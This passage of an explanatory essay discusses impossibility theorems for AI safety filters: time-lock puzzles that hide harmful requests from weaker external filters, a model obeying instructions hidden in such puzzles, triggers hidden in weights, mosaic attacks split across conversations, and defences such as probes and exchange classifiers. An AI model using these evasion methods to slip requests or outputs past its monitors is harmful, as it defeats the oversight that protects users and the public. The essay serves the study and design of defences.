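Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers believe they do because they have found no quick way to solve the known candidates, but AI has recently made some beliefs of this kind less certain.

In the original puzzle, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two large secret primes, as in the encryption method RSA. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the answer quickly, as the puzzle's maker does, so a fast way of finding the primes would break the puzzle.

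On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not name any algorithm. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it isn't public whether the affected systems are merely weaker or completely broken, and that fears about RSA are speculation. Those fears have some basis, because Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

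A weakness in RSA wouldn't necessarily help a filter, because the filter would have to find the primes in the time a user is willing to wait for a response. The known attacks are far too slow for that. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had reduced the cost of attacking old 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

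The theorem also doesn't depend on RSA, because it works with any time-lock puzzle. Researchers have recently built puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattices in November, and a group of cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). One result is a new attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but it needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the plain form of Learning With Errors uses, and some of its results strengthen the case that these lattices are secure.

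Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author of both versions of the impossibility paper, has also weighed in. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that on present evidence the mathematical foundations of cryptography are not crumbling. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

As of early December 2026, the assumption still stands, although its best-known example is in some doubt. If the assumption proved false, Ball and colleagues' proof would no longer hold, but filters would not automatically improve. Glukhov and colleagues' arguments don't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

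### What the proofs imply about real filters

None of these theorems gives a failure rate or an estimate of how long an attacker would need to find a miss. They apply equally to a filter that misses one harmful answer in ten and a filter that misses one in ten million.

The model in the main theorem is also odd because it solves puzzles and obeys any instructions it finds inside them. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outsider who filters a model without access to its internals needs a filter that works on any model. This is a good argument when the outsider is a regulator, and they conclude that government auditors should have access to models' weights. It is less persuasive for a company that filters its own model and can test its behaviour.

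They also point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for instance, a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Attackers look for worst cases, so a low average failure rate isn't enough reassurance.

Later researchers built a practical attack based on the same principle, and Ball and colleagues report that it got past the safety training of several commercial models. This supports their warning but fits poorly with their slogan that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Safety training puts the judgment inside the model, where it can use all of the model's computing power, and the attack still got past it.

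### Is a probe a weaker filter?

The main theorem does not cover probes, because it requires the filter to be external as well as weak. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) include both conditions, describing an "external black-box filter, strictly weaker than the LLM it wraps". A probe does very little computation of its own, but it is not external because it reads the model's activations.

This undermines the proof's central step, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes. An external filter fails because it lacks the computing power to solve the puzzle, but a probe can rely on the model to solve it. If the model acts on the hidden request, the request must have affected its activations, which the probe can read.

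That doesn't prove that a probe will succeed. A simple probe computes a weighted sum, and the model may represent the opened request in a form that sum doesn't detect. A probe that reads only the prompt, like the ones Google DeepMind tested, would also run too early if the model opens the puzzle while reasoning or writing its answer. Anthropic's probe keeps running through the answer.

Access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety in general either. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* describes how someone could hide a trigger in a model's weights so well that even the model couldn't find it in any reasonable time. But this concerns searching the weights before anyone uses the trigger. Detecting the trigger may be easier for a probe, which reads the activations while the model responds to it.

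Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself, but their theorems don't show that it needs both. A probe has access to the internals and uses computation the model has already done, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for using one.

Glukhov and colleagues didn't consider methods that read a model's internal representations, such as probes. Their undecidability argument still applies to these methods, since it covers every procedure that judges what a program does. The mosaic argument also applies, because the activations in one conversation contain nothing about other conversations.

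### Ways to respond

One reply to Glukhov and colleagues is to judge the request and the answer together, as an exchange classifier does. Their strict impossibility result assumes that the filter doesn't know how the user will read the answer, but the user normally has to explain the transformation to the model, and this filter can read that explanation in the request. Glukhov and colleagues agree that the result doesn't apply to such a filter. The filter still can't decide what every program does, and it can miss a mosaic spread over several conversations.

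A filter that reads both the prompt and the answer also helps against a locked request. If the model answers in plain language, the harm is visible in the answer even though it was hidden in the prompt, so an attacker would have to disguise the answer as well.

To catch mosaics, a provider has to compare conversations, as Anthropic does with Fable traffic. Doing so drops the assumption that the filter judges each part in isolation. It works only if all the parts pass through one provider that can link them to one person. If someone gets half the parts from another company's model, the provider sees only half the pattern.

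A provider could instead make the filter as powerful as the model. The main theorem would then no longer apply, because it assumes a weaker filter. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still keep the untrusted model in that case. They raise this objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but doesn't pursue goals. One answer is that a system that only judges can be as capable as the untrusted model and still be safer, because it takes no actions. The larger difficulty is the compute needed to run such a powerful filter. A cascade would need less, but a locked request may not look suspicious to a small external first stage, in which case the powerful judge never receives it.

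Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem and limiting who can do what. A provider could divide users and sources into trusted and untrusted, and keep anything untrusted away from sensitive tools and data. This approach assumes that no filter can reliably judge meaning, so it does not make safety depend on that judgment. Anthropic's verification programmes for security and biology professionals apply the same idea to a model's abilities. The weak point is then the decision about whom to trust, which can also be wrong.

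The last reply is that the proofs are correct, but an imperfect filter can still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Glukhov and colleagues agree that better detection makes a filter harder to bypass. Anthropic's exchange classifier seems to have made attacks harder, since the one attack that got every question answered took much longer to find than those against the older pair of classifiers.

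An attacker has to find an attack only once, and other people can then copy it. If the attack takes 100 hours to find and 1,000 people use it, the search time averages six minutes per person. If the company running the filter notices and patches the attack after ten people have used it, the average is ten hours. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the company discovers the attack, as well as on how hard the filter is to beat.
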